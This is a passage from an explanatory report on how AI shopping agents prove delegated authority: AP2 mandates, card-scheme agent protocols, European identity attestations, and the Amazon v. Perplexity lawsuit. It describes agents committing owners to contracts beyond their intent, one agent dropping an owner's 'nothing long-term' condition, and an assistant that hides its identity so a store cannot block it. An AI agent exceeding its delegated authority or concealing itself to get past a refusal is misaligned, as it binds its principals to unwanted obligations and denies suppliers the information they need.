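5. The credential provider, which holds the owner's card details, checks the Payment Mandates and issues a payment token.
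6. The seller checks the Checkout Mandates against its own checkout and the owner's conditions. It then asks its payment processor to take the money, and the processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the seller signs one for the order.

If the owner had waited for the agent to find a router, she would have signed the closed mandates herself and the agent would have signed nothing.

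AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign for the user after getting her approval. This is simpler for the user, but the seller has to trust that the company got her approval. The company must also keep its signing key where the agent cannot access it.

An agent could try to use one open mandate for several orders. The specification forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt, and payment companies may refuse overlapping requests. A separate rule allows repeat payments when the user wants them. Mona's café might have avoided some of its duplicate napkin orders if it had signed one mandate for each delivery.

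### A three-year alarm on a $150 mandate

A router is an easy purchase for AP2 because the shop owes nothing more after paying. ADT's current 36-month alarm offer, with its 90% exit charge, is harder. The table shows which limits an owner could put in an open mandate, assuming she pays the $99 installation fee and the first month's $49.99 together.

| What the owner wants | AP2's condition | What happens to the 36-month contract |
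|---|---|---|
| Buy only from ADT | Allowed merchants | It passes |
| Pay at most $150 today | Amount range | It passes, because the first payment is $148.99 |
| Pay at most $700 in total | Budget, with monthly reuse | Payments stop after 12 months, but the debt remains |
| Sign for one month at most | None | Nothing stops it |
| Avoid automatic renewal | None | Nothing stops it |
| Owe nothing for leaving | None | Nothing stops it |

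In the third row, the shop pays $698.88 before the budget blocks the next payment. It still owes ADT for the other 24 months, or $1,079.78 if it ends the contract then. AP2 can limit how often the agent reuses a mandate, but this does not limit how long the shop has promised to pay.

ADT would not normally see the $700 budget. The amount and budget limits are in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the seller's copy covers only sellers and items. AP2 lets companies agree to share more, but without such an agreement, ADT could in good faith accept a $1,700 commitment from a shop whose owner had set a $700 limit.

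The owner could avoid some of this by specifying the exact item. An open Checkout Mandate identifies acceptable items by product number. If an alarm company gives its monthly and three-year plans different numbers, she can list only the monthly one. This doesn't work if both plans share a number and the customer picks the contract length later on the form.

She could also wait and sign the closed mandate herself. *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for online shopping called the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the seller's full signed checkout. If the alarm company puts the 36 months and the exit charge in that checkout, her signature covers them. But if the checkout only links to the terms, her signature covers the web address and not the text on the page. The approval screen would also have to show her the exit charge.

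The most complete solution would be a new condition such as "no contract longer than a month". AP2 lets anyone define one, and a seller whose software doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. The order then stops or goes back to the user for approval. This is a good rule because it prevents sellers from ignoring limits they don't understand. But until many sellers supported the new condition, an agent bound by it could buy almost nothing without the user's approval.

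### Who signed, and whether they changed their mind

AP2 defines the user as the person who starts the task and provides the financial authority. That is enough when someone is buying shoes for themselves. In a business, though, a shop assistant who has the company card might sign a mandate for an alarm that only the owner may order. The signature would prove that the assistant approved the order, but not that the shop had given the assistant the power to sign contracts, which is the supplier's first concern.

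Every mandate can have an expiry time, and the specification recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. The examples in the documentation expire after an hour. That suits a single purchase better than it suits an agent like Luna, which ran a shop for months. Somebody would have to keep signing new mandates for such an agent, or sign a few that last much longer.

Longer mandates make withdrawal more important. Suppose the bookshop's owner signs a week-long mandate for an alarm on Monday and changes her mind on Tuesday. She can tell her agent, and AP2 recommends that agents provide a way to manage active mandates. But if the agent goes ahead on Wednesday, the alarm company may not know she has withdrawn the mandate. AP2 requires the company to check the signatures, the order and the owner's conditions, but doesn't list a check that the mandate is still in force. Developers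 could add one, because AP2's format has room for extra fields. Until they do, a short expiry time is better protection than withdrawal.

### Card schemes and research on delegation

Other payment schemes have similar limits. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 so that people could buy things inside ChatGPT. In its original design, the seller receives a payment token that works only for that seller and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until it expires. A token for $150 would cover the first alarm payment but contain nothing about the other 35 months.

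Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, mainly helps a shop recognise which agent is visiting. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the public keys of approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent and to limits the cardholder has set. Both could make fraud harder. But an approved agent with a valid card can still sign a contract that its organisation would have refused, and the original designs did not give the supplier a way to detect this.

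Tobin South and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It extends the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user, the agent and the delegation between them each get a credential, and the delegation credential describes what the agent may do. The delegation credential does not depend on a payment, so it could in principle contain a limit such as "monthly contracts only". But the supplier's software would have to be able to interpret that limit, and both sides would have to mean the same thing by "monthly".

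### Accurate records that settle nothing

Even good records from every company may not show whether the user approved a purchase. Luitel returns to the agent told to find a shirt but not to buy it. The retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task.

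Luitel suggests giving each task a reference number that travels with every request and appears in every company's records. The number would point to a signed record of the user's limits, which the retailer would check before completing the sale, but would not itself authorise anything. The agent's provider would also keep the user's original words, so investigators could compare them with the rule the agent derived from them.

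Keeping the owner's original words matters for the alarm contract. Suppose she writes "keep the shop safe, but nothing long-term", and the agent turns this into a mandate for an alarm at up to $150. She approves the draft without noticing that it omits "nothing long-term". Every signature on the resulting three-year contract is valid, and the contract satisfies every condition in the mandate. Only her original message shows that the agent left out a condition. AP2 does not specify how an agent should work out what its user wants.

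AP2's signed records would help in many other disputes, because they show which limits the user approved and what the seller offered. But as Luitel points out, the protocol does not specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records. A dispute about a three-year contract may begin in its third year, perhaps at renewal. The organisation should therefore keep the mandates, the receipts and a full copy of the terms with its register of commitments, at least until the contract has ended and the deadline for legal claims has passed.

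US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was a discussion draft in June 2026 and became a formal bill on 21 July, would address part of this problem. Luitel reports that it would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving delegated authority. The bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. NIST's draft paper of February 2026 starts with agents working inside organisations and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources, so it does not yet cover an alarm company that receives an order from a stranger's agent.

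### BankID and the European identity wallet

Payment schemes also do little to show a supplier or an authority who is signing. Sweden's BankID can confirm a person's identity, but not that of an agent such as Mona.

The European Union's updated digital identity rules, eIDAS 2, could offer another way to prove an agent's authority. They create a digital wallet that can hold electronic attestations, which are statements that other parties can verify. Rida gives the example of an attestation that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y. An attestation could also state how long the permission lasts and which actions it covers. Businesses cannot reject an attestation just because it is electronic, and some types have the same legal effect as a paper document.

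An attestation could answer the alarm company's questions more directly than a payment mandate. It can name the organisation as well as the agent, and its list of permitted actions could exclude long contracts. It could also change who has to pay. According to Rida, under most European civil law a contract that exceeds a representative's powers generally does not bind the person represented, unless apparent authority applies. A supplier that had read "up to €100" and then accepted a €1,000 order would find it hard to argue that apparent authority applied.

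This works only if suppliers can and will read attestations. Banks and telecoms companies will have to accept the wallet where the law requires strong online identification, so an internet provider may support it before an alarm company does. EU countries originally had until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet, and in December 2025 Rida described the rollout timetable as still unfolding. A café that wants its agent to sign an electricity contract this winter will probably need a person to sign instead.

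The wallet may be most useful for opening accounts. When an agent opens a free account with a wholesaler, it makes no payment, so it doesn't need a Payment Mandate. Yet the account may let the agent order goods on credit for years. The wholesaler needs to know whether the agent is authorised to accept credit, and an attestation could show this. AP2's two existing types of mandate cover checkouts and payments, but it allows developers to define new types, so they could create one for opening accounts.

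### Suppliers that refuse agents

All these schemes rely on agents to identify themselves. An agent may have a reason not to, because a supplier that can recognise agents can also refuse them.

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, which has an optional assistant that shops for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that such products could not use its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Revealing the assistant in that string would have let Amazon block it. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, placed Perplexity's decision not to do so "at the core of the dispute".

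Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how these laws apply to AI agents, according to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), in the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor.

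The appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. It reasoned, roughly, that the federal law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot be what accesses Amazon. Perplexity's servers exchange information with the user's computer and never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

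The ruling fits the view that an agent's order is its user's own act, but the court was interpreting a hacking law and did not decide who has to pay for an unwanted purchase. It also protects Perplexity more clearly than Perplexity's customers. If the user is the one accessing the store, a business that sends an agent to a supplier that has banned agents cannot assume that the agent's developer is responsible.

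Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Smith's opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

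Amazon then amended its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon now accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim might fall outside the August ruling, because an employee is not a customer using a tool. On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

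Constantin also reports that Amazon, besides going to court, blocked Meta's Muse from its store. Amazon has a commercial interest in blocking other companies' agents because it launched its own agent products in 2025, but smaller suppliers may have better reasons to refuse them. A wholesaler that has received a dozen emails headed "EMERGENCY" from a café's agent might reasonably ask to deal with a person.

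An organisation that disguises its agent to get past such a refusal deprives the supplier of information it needs to judge the order. The organisation also risks losing its account if the supplier's terms forbid agents. The agent can still compare prices elsewhere and prepare the order for an employee to place.
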